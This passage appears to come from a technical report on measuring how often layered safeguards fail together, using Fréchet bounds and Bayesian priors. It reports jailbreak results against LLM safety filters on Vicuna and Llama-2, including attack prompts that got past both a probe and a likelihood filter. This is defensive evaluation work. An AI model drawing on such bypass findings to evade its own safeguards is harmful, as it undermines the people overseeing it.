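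Littlewood and Strigini use the internet's 13 root name servers to show how much the benefit of extra servers depends on the method of attack. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, the effort multiplies by 13. If all the servers have the same back door, the extra servers add almost no effort. And if corrupting a single server is enough to subvert the others, more servers give the attacker more places to start. They recommend making each layer especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others, and measuring performance separately for each type of attack and each operating condition, such as heavy traffic.

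The Fréchet limits still hold under attack, but only for miss rates measured on the attacker's inputs. Miss rates measured on other inputs can be far off, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show. Their middle-layer probe missed 11 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests to Vicuna, so the Fréchet ceiling on that probe and any other filter both missing was 11% for those requests. The likelihood filter caught all 100 prompts that carried a string of odd characters from an older attack. But 96% of the 800 prompts in their same-prompt comparison on Vicuna got past both the probe and the likelihood filter.

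Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a measurement of diversity is specific to one combination of stack, attacker and protected model. A developer can still test against attackers, but should count whole attack campaigns rather than single prompts. If 29 independent campaigns against the deployed stack all fail, the chance that another campaign of the same kind and budget succeeds is at most 10%, with 95% confidence. The campaigns have to target the assembled stack, because separate attacks on its layers understated how often it failed. When all 300 attempts on their full stack around Llama-2 failed, Alotaibi and Ahmed reported finding no successful attack within the search budget, rather than a success rate of zero.

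### Adding expert judgement to test results

Assessors who can't run thousands of tests sometimes combine fewer tests with expert opinion. They express the opinion as a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before testing, and update it with the test results using Bayes' theorem.

Kristiansen (2011), in *A component-based approach for assessing reliability of compound software*, examines an earlier method of this kind by Cukic, Smidts and their colleagues. The method seems pessimistic because it starts with only a 1% belief that a program's failure rate is below the target of 1 in 10,000. Yet it reaches 99% confidence after 6,831 tests without a failure, while a classical test needs about 46,000. It needs fewer tests because it spreads the other 99% of belief evenly over all failure rates up to 100%, and most of those rates are so high that a few tests would reveal a failure.

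Kristiansen therefore lets an expert set an upper limit on the failure rate. For two safeguards, the Fréchet ceiling can serve as that limit. Suppose an assessor gives a 1% probability to a joint miss rate of at most 0.001. If the remaining 99% is spread evenly up to a rate of 1, about 1,060 clean tests raise that probability to 95%. If it is spread evenly between 0.001 and a Fréchet ceiling of 0.01, the assessor needs about 5,340. Ruling out the highest rates makes the claim harder to support because the 99% is then spread over lower rates, which take more tests to exclude.

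In their later paper, Kristiansen and colleagues apply the method to joint failures of two components in a phone-based positioning system, which fail 1% and 0.1% of the time. Assuming positive dependence, their joint failure rate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. To show with 99% confidence that this rate is below about 1 in 10,000, a classical test needs 46,557 clean runs. A flat prior over the permitted interval raises the number to 51,793, because the prior excludes the very low rates that best fit clean runs. A prior that gives much more weight to low rates reduces it to 951, according to the paper. But by the paper's formula, that prior already gives a 99.8% probability that the target is met, so no tests would be needed.

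The table below shows the same calculation for two safeguards that each miss 1%, with positive dependence and a target of 0.001 at 95%. The last three rows use the same family of priors as the paper, putting progressively more weight on low rates.

| Prior for the joint miss rate | Prior average, per 10,000 | Prior belief that the target is met | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (classical test) | – | – | 2,995 |
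| Flat from 1 to 100 in 10,000 | 50.5 | 9% | 3,326 |
| Leaning towards low rates | 10 | 61% | about 2,340 |
| Leaning further | 4.2 | 94% | about 160 |
| Leaning slightly further still | 4.0 | 95% | 0 |

Moving from the flat prior to the one with an average of 4.2 reduces the number of tests needed by almost 3,200. The expert's opinion replaces those tests, so it needs about as much support as they would have provided.

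In a thesis, Kristiansen proposes that experts score features of a pair of components from 0 to 1, such as how similar the development methods were and whether the same team built both, and use the scores to shift the prior up or down. For AI safeguards, the features might include shared training data or a shared base model. There is little evidence on how far such scores should move the prior. In a study of programs from an online contest, Kristiansen and co-workers found that mature programs with very different code measurements, such as length and vocabulary, rarely failed together. Similar measurements did not predict whether programs would fail together.

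Even a reasonable-looking prior can give absurd results. Littlewood and colleagues assumed that the failure rates of two channels of a protection system were known exactly, at 10 and 5 in 10,000 demands, and put a flat prior on their joint failure rate. If neither channel failed in 10,000 tests, the median estimate of the joint rate rose from 2.5 to 4.2 in 10,000. With the separate rates fixed, a higher joint rate means that failures occur on fewer demands, so a run without failures is more likely. An assessor who saw such a run should instead doubt the separate rates.
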